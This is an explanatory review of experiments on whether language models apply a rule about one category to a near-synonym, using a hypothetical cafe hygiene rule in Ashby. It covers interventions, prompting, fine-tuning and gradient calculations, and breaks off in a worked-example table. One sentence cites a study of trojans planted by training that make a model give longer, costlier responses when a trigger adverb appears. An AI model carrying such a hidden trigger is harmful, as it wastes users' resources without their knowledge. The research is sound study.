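Rodriguez and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out what the models relied on to reach their answers. Suppose one prompt, the base, states that birds are daxable and asks whether orchids are. The model should answer no. A second prompt, the source, states the same rule but asks about robins, so the model should answer yes. The team hypothesized that the model computes whether the second noun is a kind of the first and bases its answer on the result. If so, copying that result from the source into the base should make the model say yes about orchids, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

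Copying the whole representation would be a crude test, since it also carries over everything else that the source contains. The team needed to copy only the part that encodes membership. That part is unlikely to sit in a few separate entries of the list of numbers. It may lie along a direction that mixes many of them, as a diagonal road on a map mixes north and east. A method called distributed alignment search looks for such directions. In simplified form, it replaces the representation at a chosen layer and token as follows:

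h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the representations at the same place in the two prompts, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies along the chosen directions. h_new equals h_source if P keeps the whole difference, and h_base if P keeps none of it.

The search then works in four steps:

1. Run the source prompt and record the representation at the chosen place.
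2. Run the base prompt up to that place, swap in h_new and let the model finish.
3. Compare the answer with the one the hypothesis predicts.
4. Adjust P to make the predicted answer more likely, and repeat with other pairs of prompts. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

After training on 3,000 prompts, the team measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new prompts on which the swap produced the predicted answer.

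Swaps had little effect at the first noun but worked much better at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. This makes sense because the model can't compare the two nouns until it reaches the second one.

A flexible search can sometimes find directions that force the right answers without showing how the model works. As a control, the team trained the search to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of yes and no. Accuracy was always lower than in the real task, so the search was finding something the model already used and could not force arbitrary answers.

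The team next tested whether the directions encoded membership or similarity. In the paper's "ambiguous" setting, they trained the search only on pairs where membership and similarity agree, like "shovel" and "ham" for garden tools, so directions for either would do equally well. They then tested the swap on pairs where the two conflict, like "hose" and "spear". Accuracy fell substantially in all four models and at every place they tried, so the search had tended to find directions for similarity. This might mean only that similarity is easier to find.

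In the unambiguous setting, the search trained on all kinds of pairs, including conflicting ones, so only directions for membership could give the predicted answer every time. The team again tested the directions it found on the conflicting pairs. The table gives the best accuracy for each model.

| Model | SPoSE: all pairs | SPoSE: conflicting pairs | Word sense: all pairs | Word sense: conflicting pairs |
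|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In the conflicting pairs, the non-members are more similar to the category than the members are. Directions that encoded only similarity should therefore have failed on most of these pairs, while directions that encoded only membership should have worked as well on them as on the rest. The results fell between these two predictions. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled, meaning that the models don't represent membership separately from similarity.

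Part of the drop is probably because the models themselves gave more wrong answers on the conflicting pairs. If a model wrongly treats a spear as a garden tool, copying from a prompt about spears will carry over the mistake. Similarity would still affect the answers, but it could do so before the model reaches a fairly clear yes or no about membership.

The drop also varied with the kind of similarity, from 17 or 18 points with SPoSE to only 3 to 5 with word senses. The association explanation is about words that appear in similar contexts. The word-sense measure is meant to capture that kind of similarity, but it had less effect. The models seem to have responded more to likeness between the things themselves. However, the two sets contained different non-members, so the comparison isn't exact.

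The study's main limitation for the cafe question is that it tests whether a model extends a property from a category to its members, and includes no synonyms as such. It is also limited by its use of invented properties, because a model might rely less on overall similarity if the rule concerned something recognizable, like hygiene.

### From the narrower word to the broader one

An appendix to the same paper covers the direction in the original question, from "cafe" to "restaurant". Rodriguez and colleagues swapped the two nouns in every pair of category and member, so that the prompt stated that robins are daxable and asked about birds. By strict logic, the answer should change from yes to no. It did in 24% of pairs for Gemma 2 2B, 37% for Mistral, 38% for Llama 3 and 49% for Gemma 2 9B. In many of the remaining pairs, the models extended the property in both directions, which is often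 a reasonable guess.

Wording had a large effect. The figure for Gemma 2 2B rose from 24% to 55% with a slightly different prompt in the model's usual chat format. Results from a single prompt could therefore be quite misleading about how readily a model extends a rule about cafes to restaurants.

Direction mattered more inside the models than it appeared to from their answers. The team took swaps that had turned a no into a yes for "birds, so robins" and tried them on the reversed prompts. At the last token of the second noun, the swaps worked on only 7% to 8% of the reversed prompts in Gemma 2 9B and 6% to 16% in Llama 3, but on 71% to 77% in Gemma 2 2B. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 must have used more than cosine similarity at that token. At the last token of the whole prompt, the swaps worked on 39% to 57% of the reversed prompts in Gemma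 2 9B and Llama 3. There, the models may have been representing their coming answer more than the relation between the nouns.

### How much of a category a sentence covers

No published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on category-based induction with near-synonyms, or even with ordinary pairs like robins and birds. The closest recent experiment uses small open models. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested how far these models extend a property when a rule mentions "all bears", "bears" or "some bears". People, including four-year-olds, extend a new property to a particular bear most readily after "all bears" and least readily after "some bears".

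The researchers screened 10 models that accept both images and text, testing whether each could recognize categories reliably in pictures and answer simple questions about "all" and "some". Only two passed, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. In the main test, the researchers told these models, for example, that "bears have the T9 hormone" and asked whether "my bear" has it. They used 100 categories, 10 invented properties and four prompt phrasings, for 12,000 text-only questions and another 60,000 with pictures. Both models followed the human order, with "all" first, the plain plural next and "some" last.

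The plain plural had less force for inanimate categories than for animals, so "cafes must post their rating" might be weaker than "all cafes must post their rating" even when the question is about a cafe. A weakly learned rule makes the denominator of relative transfer small. "All cafes" may not make a model more willing to include restaurants, and it might make the model less willing by suggesting that whoever wrote the rule meant cafes specifically.

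Padmanabhan and colleagues also looked at how the 8-billion-parameter model represents these sentences, after adding versions with "every bear", "a bear" and "certain bears". In the middle layers, "every bear" was grouped with "all bears", "a bear" with "bears", and "certain bears" with "some bears". If the representations depended only on surface form, the six types of sentence should have formed six separate groups. The result counts somewhat against a purely string-based account of how models read a rule, although these near-synonyms are words for quantity, not for categories. The team didn't test by intervention whether the model uses this grouping, and they looked mainly at two dimensions of the representations.

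A plain plural normally allows exceptions, so "birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with such sentences. In one pattern, a rule about a narrower category overrides a general rule. A model told that birds fly, that penguins are birds that don't fly and that Tweety is a penguin should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. Several of the strongest models did well across the patterns, but most of the 28 either treated the plain plural as meaning "all" or failed to distinguish certain conclusions from likely ones. A model that makes either error would apply a loose rule about restaurants to cafes too confidently.

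Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by about 11% on average among models that scored above 75% without it, though the effect varied widely between models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored them against expert opinion, which ordinary people don't always share.

*DERELAB* (2026) describes a newer benchmark for the same kind of exception, in which a property passes down a hierarchy of invented categories unless a later statement blocks it. The prompt gives the whole hierarchy, so the benchmark can test whether a model reasons correctly from a stated relation, whereas in the cafe case the model has to supply the relation itself.

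The balance between rules and similarity may also depend on the subject, so the strong effect of similarity in judgments about birds and tools may not hold for every kind of concept. In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. After seeing 16, a player could choose other powers of two or simply numbers near 16. Bazigaran and Sohn, in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that people did both, even after a single example, while models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples. The findings about models come mostly from OpenAI's o1-mini, and the other three models generalized less well.

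### The same instruction under another name

The string explanation looks weak when the rule is in the prompt, because models can usually recognize a thing under a name that the prompt hasn't used. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) reports a test of a robot-control model. The instruction identifies a bowl by a landmark, and the researchers replaced the word for the landmark with one of five synonyms. The robot went to the right bowl in 237 of 250 attempts in one task and 223 of 250 in another. With invented words, it did so in 0 of 150 and 4 of 150. In the second task, 81 attempts with synonyms failed, but the robot had approached the right bowl in 54 of them, so counting only finished tasks would have understated how well the model understood the synonyms.

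A prohibition can also work when it describes a concept without naming it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), the researchers told models to avoid a concept, sometimes naming it and sometimes only describing it. The names they checked for appeared 10% of the time when the prompt didn't bring up the concept, but disappeared under both kinds of prohibition. A model given only a description has to infer which words to avoid. Even without the names, the output still leaned slightly towards the forbidden concept.

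Both experiments concern different names for the same thing, and neither gives the model a reason to treat two close categories differently. Cafes and restaurants are close enough that whether a rule for one extends to the other can depend on the rule's purpose.

### When the purpose of a rule goes beyond its wording

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with rules such as "no dogs" in a restaurant. In the prompt, they also gave the rule's purpose, to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers, then described a case and asked whether the person had broken the rule. A visitor with an unruly dog violates both the wording and the purpose. A blind visitor with a quiet guide dog violates only the wording, and a visitor with a squawking parrot violates only the purpose. The parrot is the interesting case because the rule's wording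 doesn't cover parrots, so the rule applies to them only through what they share with noisy dogs.

The researchers also used three other rules, about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. They compared 115 people with four models from 2024, using both published cases and new ones written after the models' training data ended. On a seven-point scale, the models' agreement that someone had broken the rule rose by roughly 2.6 to 4.2 points when the act violated the rule's wording, and by 1.7 to 3.2 points when it violated the rule's purpose. Both the models and the people gave less weight to wording in the new cases than in the published ones, which the researchers hadn't expected. A model that only reproduced published answers would be unlikely to match people in this way.

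In a later experiment with yes-or-no answers, when a case violated only the rule's purpose, Claude 3 Opus said that the person had broken the rule about a fifth of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about half the time. When a case violated only the wording, the figures were 89% to 98% for Claude and 54% to 70% for Gemini. Each range covers two conditions, in which the model was told it had either very little time or time to reflect. Claude 3 Opus would presumably be less willing than Gemini 1.5 Pro to extend a written rule about cafes to a restaurant.

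The August 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them still responded to both wording and purpose. The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which made no detectable difference for most of them. In Claude Sonnet 5, more reasoning reduced the effect of breaking the wording from 0.79 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, making that model somewhat less literal. But in a small sample of written reasoning from several models, most of the text was about the wording, even when a case broke only the purpose.

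These results fit the concept explanation better than the other two. Under the string explanation, a model would follow the word "dog" alone and treat a guide dog like any other dog. Under the association explanation, the rule would spread from dogs to parrots by about the same amount whatever its purpose. But the main results pool the four rules, and not all of them involve a second category. For example, the case that violates only the purpose of the shoe rule is a visitor with dirty bare feet. The prompt also states the purpose, whereas a model asked about Ashby's cafes would have to guess why the rule exists. Stating the hygiene rule's purpose in only some prompts would show how much of the transfer depends on being told.

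The same problem arises with contracts, where disputes often depend on whether a word covers an unusual case. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance claims. In one, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and the model has to say whether this includes a navigation system. The researchers worded each question nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or asking whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.

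Some of those wordings would confuse people too. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the judgments agreed in only a third of cases. GPT-4 came closest to human opinion, but even with the best wording and a cutoff fitted to the human answers, its probabilities matched the majority view on 83% of claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one claim, a sculptor's bathtub leaked paint, and the policy covered escaping water. GPT-4 gave a high probability that the claim was covered, but only 17% of people thought it was.

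Most of the 15 models were small, and the researchers chose models with little or no training beyond basic instruction following. Nunes and colleagues found much steadier results with four newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across four sets of instructions and two versions of the answer scale, the median correlation with human judgments was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.77. But their variations were milder than double negatives, and their prompts explained the purpose of each rule, which the insurance policies did not.

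## When the rule is learned by fine-tuning

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on several hundred questions about Ashby's cafes, with answers that all follow the hygiene rule. A customer then asks the model about a restaurant in Ashby. The rule is no longer in the prompt, so whether the model applies it to the restaurant depends mainly on how training on text about cafes changed the weights.

Training data can present a rule through examples, such as a list of cafes with the right answer for each, or through statements, such as "Cafes in Ashby must post their ratings". Models learn differently from the two, and examples usually have the stronger effect.

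### From Paris to Munich

The largest test of whether a lesson taught by examples reaches untaught words comes from Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They started from relations that models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each possible answer a random new label. For example, Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". Paris then goes with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra. If e(u) is the known answer for a subject u, and π is the random assignment of labels to answers, the new relation is

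new answer for u = π(e(u))

The researchers fine-tuned a model on the animals paired with some places and then asked it about others. For example, they trained it to answer "crab" for Paris and several other European places, then tested whether it would answer "crab" for Munich. Neither the training text nor the question mentioned continents or the relabeling. The model couldn't have known the animals in advance, so apart from luck, it could get Munich right only by treating it like the European places in its training data.

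To avoid teaching the models falsehoods about the world, the researchers presented the facts as fiction. The training sentences described a novel in which each entry in a book called the Breviary has an animal emblem, and ended with lines such as "The emblem of Italy shows the crab". The researchers trained the models on four wordings of each fact and kept a fifth for the final test. The fifth asked about a medallion instead of an emblem. They excluded any animal that was close in WordNet to the subjects or answers of a relation, so that a model couldn't rely on an existing link between a word and its label.

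The researchers used 70 relations, including the city where a company has its headquarters and the official language of a town's country. Each relation had at least five possible answers, and each answer had at least four taught subjects and one held-out subject, which was left out of training. They fine-tuned 11 open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, separately on each relation, producing 770 fine-tuned models. Training updated all the weights and went through the data 20 times, so each fact appeared 80 times.

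An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right animal a higher probability than any other animal in that relation. With five animals, random guessing would be right a fifth of the time. Every model had an accuracy of 1.00 on the taught subjects in every relation, so a failure on Munich can't be due to the model only partly learning what it was taught about Paris.

Of the 770 fine-tuned models, 13 made no mistakes on the held-out subjects. Mehri and Schütze plot the accuracy for each relation and model but don't give an overall average, because they are mainly interested in why some relations generalize better than others.

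### Knowing a fact and building on it

Their hypothesis was that a new lesson generalizes along distinctions that a linear probe can read from the model before fine-tuning. To test this, they took the original model's representation of "Paris" in the prompt "Paris is located in" and reduced it to 16 numbers, z. These numbers describe where Paris lies along the 16 directions in which the subjects' representations vary most, rescaled so that each direction counts equally. A probe then turned the numbers into a probability for each continent:

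p(answer | z) = softmax(Wz + b)

Here W and b are the values the probe learns, and softmax converts any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers always tested the probe on subjects it hadn't trained on. They defined a relation's pre-linearity as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For example, if the probe is right 75% of the time and the most common answer would be right 20% of the time, the pre-linearity is 0.55.

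Within each model, pre-linearity correlated strongly with accuracy on the held-out subjects across the 70 relations (0.87 to 0.92). A probe fitted before the model was trained on any crab examples therefore accounts for about 76% to 85% of the variance in accuracy between relations.

A relation might both suit the probe and generalize well for simpler reasons. The model might recall that relation more accurately, the relation might have fewer possible answers or more taught subjects, or its subjects might be more common in pretraining text. When Mehri and Schütze controlled for all four factors at once, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. It was nearly the same when they drew new random labels or replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, though they tried these categories on only one model.

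The original model's ability to recall a relation, for example by choosing the right continent for Munich, was a weaker predictor of accuracy on held-out subjects. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.74, and it fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. A model can therefore recall that Munich is in Europe and still not extend the crab to it. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert, and call facts that support new learning active. If the same is true of words for categories, a model's answer to whether a cafe is a kind of restaurant won't reliably predict whether a rule learned for one will extend to the other.

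Part of the high correlation is perhaps unsurprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model do nearly the same job. Both learn from the same subjects to sort words into groups, and the new groups are the old ones with different labels. The result would make sense if fine-tuning mostly added a simple readout to existing representations. But the researchers didn't change how readable a relation was to see whether generalization changed with it, so they haven't shown that one causes the other.

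The mistakes give this interpretation some further support. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect treated Munich as Asian, so each wrong animal corresponds to a wrong continent. The researchers collected 37,571 mistakes and checked which of several explanations predicted each one, dividing the credit equally when more than one did. The probe's three most likely answers accounted for 21.5% of the mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. The original model's three most likely answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

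One rival explanation, close to pure association, predicted that a model would give Munich the most common label among the five taught places whose representations had the highest cosine similarity to Munich's. Mehri and Schütze report that the probe predicted mistakes better than any of the alternatives they tried. However, the probe made three guesses for each mistake and the nearest-neighbor method made only one, so the comparison is uneven.

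### Many taught places, one taught word

The main difference from the cafe case is the number of taught words. If a model learns only "Paris: crab", the crab could belong to Europe, France, capital cities or Paris alone. Adding Munich's neighbors and a few Asian cities with a different animal rules out most of these possibilities. Mehri and Schütze's models always had at least four taught subjects for each label and at least four other labels for contrast, whereas a lesson about "cafe" has one taught word and perhaps no contrast. Their results therefore don't show that a rule will transfer from a single word. To make the cases more alike, the company could train its model on cafes, diners and bistros, with garages as a contrast, and then ask about restaurants.

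The labels were also as arbitrary as "daxable", so the only clue to where "crab" belonged was the pattern in the examples.

Six of the relations come close to changing the rule while keeping the words the same. They draw on the same pool of 300 towns but group them by region, official language, latitude, longitude, elevation or population. Kiruna, a small town in northern Sweden, would share a label with other Swedish towns in one relation and with small towns anywhere in the world in another. If each label spread to the most similar towns overall, a model could do well only on the relations that matched that similarity. Comparing these six relations could therefore help distinguish association from something more selective. However, the published correlations pool them with other relations, and a grouping that is easy to read may also contribute a lot to overall similarity.

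Fine-tuning rarely helps with untaught words that share no answer with the taught ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 400 biological terms and their official identifiers, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". Knowing one identifier barely helps in working out another. Of 379 untaught terms that the model originally got wrong, it gave the right identifier for only about 22 (5.8%) at any point in training. It was more likely to do so if it had produced that identifier at least once in 50 attempts before training, so training may have brought out facts the model had already partly learned instead of adding new ones.

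Training can also damage what a model knows about untaught words. Among the few dozen terms that Llama got right before training, it was more likely to get the ones left out of training wrong afterward. This general damage could hide part of a lesson's effect on restaurants, which is another reason to measure relative transfer against a control word.

An earlier paper, *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), came closer to teaching a rule for a single word. It studied how models extend a new property from one or more concepts, such as robins, to others, such as sparrows and canaries. The models tended to extend the property more readily to members of the same category. But robins and sparrows are different kinds of bird, so the results don't show whether models extend a property between near-synonyms.

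### When training states the rule

A company might prefer to put the rule itself in the training data. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023), an early study, suggests that such statements have a small effect when they compete with examples. Meinke and Evans trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse questions about injured body parts, such as an infected ear, and to help with damaged objects, such as a broken chair. Each training run used 12 body parts and 12 objects and held out four of each.

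After fine-tuning on a dozen examples each of body parts and objects, without any statement of the rule, the model sorted held-out body parts and objects correctly 95% of the time. Its median probability of starting an answer with "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts. The refusal taught for ears and other body parts therefore extended to new ones. The model may have relied on a category of body parts, or only on the similar representations of words such as "ear" and "hip".

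The researchers then added statements about some of the held-out items, in up to 200 wordings. One told chatbots always to answer questions about toes, for instance, although every example involving a body part showed a refusal. They measured how far the statements changed the model's preference:

effect = log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with statements − log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without them

Meinke and Evans reversed the sign for statements that called for a refusal, so a positive effect always meant that the model had moved in the direction of the statement. The average effect was 0.58 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.94). They compare this with a rise from 1% to 3% in the chance that the model helps. But an effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 1% chance only to about 1.8%. Either way, the model would still almost always refuse to discuss toes.

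A second experiment is closer to the question about cafes, because it taught a rule under one name and tested it under another. The models wrote short profiles of teachers from different countries. In one version of the examples, 80% of the teachers in European countries were men and 80% of those in African countries were women. Extra statements described countries the examples left out, saying for instance that hardly any teachers in Italy are men. In one condition, the researchers then asked for a teacher from the country's capital. In another, the statements named only some of the country's largest cities, and the question named the country. The table gives the effect of the statements in the same units as before.

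| Model | Country to same country | Country to its capital | Cities to their country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough counterpart of relative transfer, though without a control word. The ratio is 0.60 for GPT-3, 0.24 for the smaller Llama model and 0.46 for the larger one. A statement about Italy affected answers about Rome about a quarter to three-fifths as much as it affected answers about Italy. Statements about cities affected answers about their country 30% to 42% as much as statements that named the country. It makes sense that their effect was weaker, because a fact about a few cities may not hold for the whole country.

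Meinke and Evans tested whether the models were only matching keywords, since "Female" might have become more likely after "Italy" just because the two words appeared together in a statement. They rewrote the statements with words such as "women" and "men" but kept "Female" and "Male" in the profiles. The effect shrank but remained, at 0.35 in GPT-3 and 1.06 in the smaller Llama model. A clear effect also remained when they reversed the order of the profile in the one model they tested this way, so that it had to choose a teacher's name before stating the gender.

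These checks are evidence against the string explanation, because neither the name of the place nor the word for the gender has to match. They are much weaker evidence against the association explanation. "Rome" and "Italy" often appear together, and so do "women" and "female", so what the model learns about one word could carry over to the other without any reasoning about geography. The experiment also doesn't include a rule that should apply only to the country. If a statement about the length of Italy's coastline had affected answers about Rome just as much, that would have pointed to association.

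### Conclusions that depend on the prompt

A model can draw more conclusions from information in its prompt than from the same information learned by fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects with real-world properties, then replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and "warm-blooded" became "rony". The model could learn how the words were related only from 2,200 short articles and sets of questions and answers.

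In one condition, the researchers fine-tuned the model on these documents. In the other, they put about an eighth of them in the prompt, since many facts appeared more than once and the model did worse with very long prompts. The questions were of four kinds:

- Rewordings of facts in the documents.
- Reversals, such as going from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds".
- Simple deductions, such as concluding that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony.
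- Category holdouts, in which the documents gave only one fact about a category, namely the broader category it belonged to. The model had to work out everything that followed.

The wrong options were hard to dismiss because each was true of something else in the documents. Overall, the model did better with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning, especially on reversals and deductions. On category holdouts, however, it did poorly either way, and hardly any better with the documents in the prompt.

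A category holdout is like telling a model only that cafes are restaurants and then asking which rules for restaurants apply to cafes. The poor results fit what Sobotka and colleagues found with invented entities, where models extended a new property to a sibling only if other facts had already linked the two. A single statement that one thing is a kind of another may do little to make a model treat them alike. This should be less of a problem for cafes and restaurants, which pretraining has already linked.

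The results for reversals also suggest that supporting facts matter. On another dataset, in which each fictional celebrity had a separate description, the fine-tuned model almost never found the name from the description, while the same model with the data in its prompt was nearly perfect. Within the hierarchy, however, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts provided an indirect route, which they note may be associative rather than logical. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may conclude that eagles are birds because it has also learned that eagles have wings.

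Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's strength with prompts to improve fine-tuning. They gave it the training documents in a prompt, asked it to write out what followed from each one, and added those conclusions to the training data. This improved the fine-tuned model on the different kinds of question, and in many cases it did better than the model with the documents in its prompt. The method uses extra computing time before training to state conclusions that the model would otherwise have to reach by itself later, and it adds no outside information.

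The added conclusions helped most when the model was trained on each sentence separately. If several versions of a fact appear together, the earlier ones make the later ones easy to predict, so the model learns less from them. Without the added conclusions, splitting the documents into sentences sometimes made the results worse.

This method would need care with the cafe rule, because the researchers asked the model for logical consequences, and the rule doesn't logically imply anything about restaurants. A looser request might produce "Restaurants in Ashby probably have to post their ratings too", but it might just as easily extend the rule about table service, and fine-tuning would then teach the model that mistake. Adding restaurants to the training data would also make "restaurant" a taught word, so it could no longer be used to measure relative transfer.

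The gap between prompts and fine-tuning may be larger with ordinary words than with nonsense ones. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model used the data in its prompt much less effectively. But on some tests, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning, and the researchers didn't test other companies' models.

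### Trained on "book", asked for a "novel"

Most of these experiments involve places, body parts or invented words, but the most direct test of synonyms after fine-tuning involves a skill. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies models that carry out household tasks in a simulated home, such as putting a book on a side table. The models were fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the choices that lead to success. Throughout training, the instructions used the same fixed names for objects as the simulated home.

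The researchers rewrote 226 instructions in 29 ways, producing 6,554 new versions. Some changed the verb or turned the command into a question, and others replaced the name of an object, so that "book" became "novel" or "side table" became "end table". One trained 7-billion-parameter model completed 95.8% of tasks with the original instructions and 61.8% with the rewritten ones. Renaming objects lowered completion rates the most, and trained models of this size typically completed fewer than 20% of tasks when instructions used the new names. Adding a word while keeping the original name, as in "hardcover book", made little difference.

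Narrow training does not seem to have made the 7-billion-parameter models forget what the synonyms meant, which would have been the obvious explanation. The researchers gave each model a synonym and asked it to choose the matching object from the full list of names. The 7-billion-parameter models were right nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing, and training had hardly changed their scores.

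When given a synonym, the trained models often failed to pick up the right object even when they could see it. Kim and colleagues looked at every step at which a model could see the object and hadn't yet picked it up. With the original name, trained models picked it up at over 90% of these steps. With a synonym, they did so at only 20% to 56%, depending on the model. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model picked it up at 41.3% of these steps with synonyms, and some of the trained versions did worse, even though training had improved their performance with the original name.

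This looks much like the string explanation. It also resembles Mehri and Schütze's result about inert facts, since the models had learned what the synonym meant but didn't use that knowledge in the task. During training, the name in the instruction always matched the label in the home exactly, so a model could succeed by matching strings. Training on cafes could have a similar effect if every question includes the word "cafe". But this can't be the full explanation, because Mehri and Schütze's models could also have memorized each place separately, and many of them still generalized to new places. Several of their taught words shared a label, which may have led the models to use what those words had in common.

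The failures may also reflect a sensible search strategy, because a model can see only part of the home at a time. If it has to find a novel and comes across a "book", something labeled "novel" may be in the next drawer. The knowledge test removed that uncertainty by listing all possible names. Kim and colleagues addressed the problem with a separate program that estimates whether a better match is likely to turn up and, if not, replaces "novel" with "book" in the instruction. This raised success with synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points without further training, which confirms that the models could still do the tasks under the old names.

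*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more generalization. A behavior that training had tied to one adverb also appeared with the adverb's synonyms, though a model without that training showed a weaker form of the same effect.

The robot in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* only partly extended what it had learned to synonyms. It was fine-tuned on tasks that used one word for each landmark, with the language-processing part of the model left unchanged. Synonyms usually led it to the right bowl, but it completed one task in only 67.6% of attempts with them, compared with 100% with the original word. On another task, where the original word was "ramekin", it succeeded in 12.8% of attempts with synonyms and 70.9% with invented words. Neither shared meaning nor a simple failure to recognize new strings would predict that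 familiar words with the right meaning would do worse than invented ones.

Further fine-tuning with varied landmark words restored performance on the task with the 67.6% success rate, even for synonyms left out of that training. More training on the original instructions didn't help. Teaching the cafe rule under several names might likewise lead the model to apply it to a name left out of training. However, the robot's synonyms all referred to the same landmark, while a restaurant isn't always a cafe.

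## How a weight update for one word changes another

Fine-tuning a model on Ashby's cafes can change its answers about restaurants because the model uses many of the same weights for both. A short calculus derivation gives the approximate size of the change from a single training step.

### One training step

Let x be a question about a cafe, where the right answer is "yes", and let x′ be the same question about a restaurant. Let f be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The model's probability of answering "yes" is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The loss L(x) measures how wrong the answer to x is.

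The gradient of such a quantity, written with the symbol ∇, is a list with one entry for every weight in the model. Each entry is the rate at which the quantity would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving every weight in the direction opposite to the gradient:

new weights = old weights − η ∇L(x)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the step is small, each weight changes the restaurant score by roughly the distance the weight moved times its entry in ∇f(x′). Adding up these effects gives a dot product:

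Δf(x′) ≈ −η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) determines which weights change when the model is trained on the cafe question, and ∇f(x′) shows which weights the restaurant score depends on. If the two gradients have no weights in common, the dot product is zero and the restaurant score doesn't change. The minus sign is there because training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. For a question whose answer is "yes", its gradient is −(1 − p) ∇f(x), where p is the model's current probability for x. Substituting this gives

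Δf(x′) ≈ η (1 − p) ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

The factor 1 − p is the prediction gap. It is large while the model still gets the cafe question wrong and shrinks towards zero as the model learns the answer, so most of the spread to the other question happens early in training. The dot product measures how similar the two questions are for the purposes of training.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives a version of the formula for any number of possible answers. It has an extra normalization factor that converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities, since raising one answer's probability must lower the others'. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this approach to study how language models change during fine-tuning. Longer answers are harder to analyze because the model produces them token by token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026)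 therefore applies the formula only to the first token, which is enough for a plain "yes" or "no".

The idea predates its use on language models. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), Pruthi, Liu and colleagues added up the same kind of dot product over many training steps to find which examples had helped or harmed a prediction. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, the formula's predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

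### A worked example

Suppose a model represents each kind of place by three numbers, v, and computes its score with three weights, w:

f = w · v − 3

The −3 is a fixed bias towards "no". The invented representations are cafe = (0.8, 0.6, 0), restaurant = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and library = (0, 0, 1). All have length 1, so their dot products equal their cosines, which are 0.64 for cafe and restaurant and 0 for cafe and library.

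In this model, the gradient of the score is v, so each training step on "cafe" adds a multiple of the cafe vector to the weights. If the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1, the first step raises the score for "cafe" by 0.95 and the score for "restaurant" by 0.95 × 0.64, or 0.61. Suppose training stops when the weights reach (4.8, 3.6, 0), which is 6 times the cafe vector.

| Place | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
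|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe | −3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
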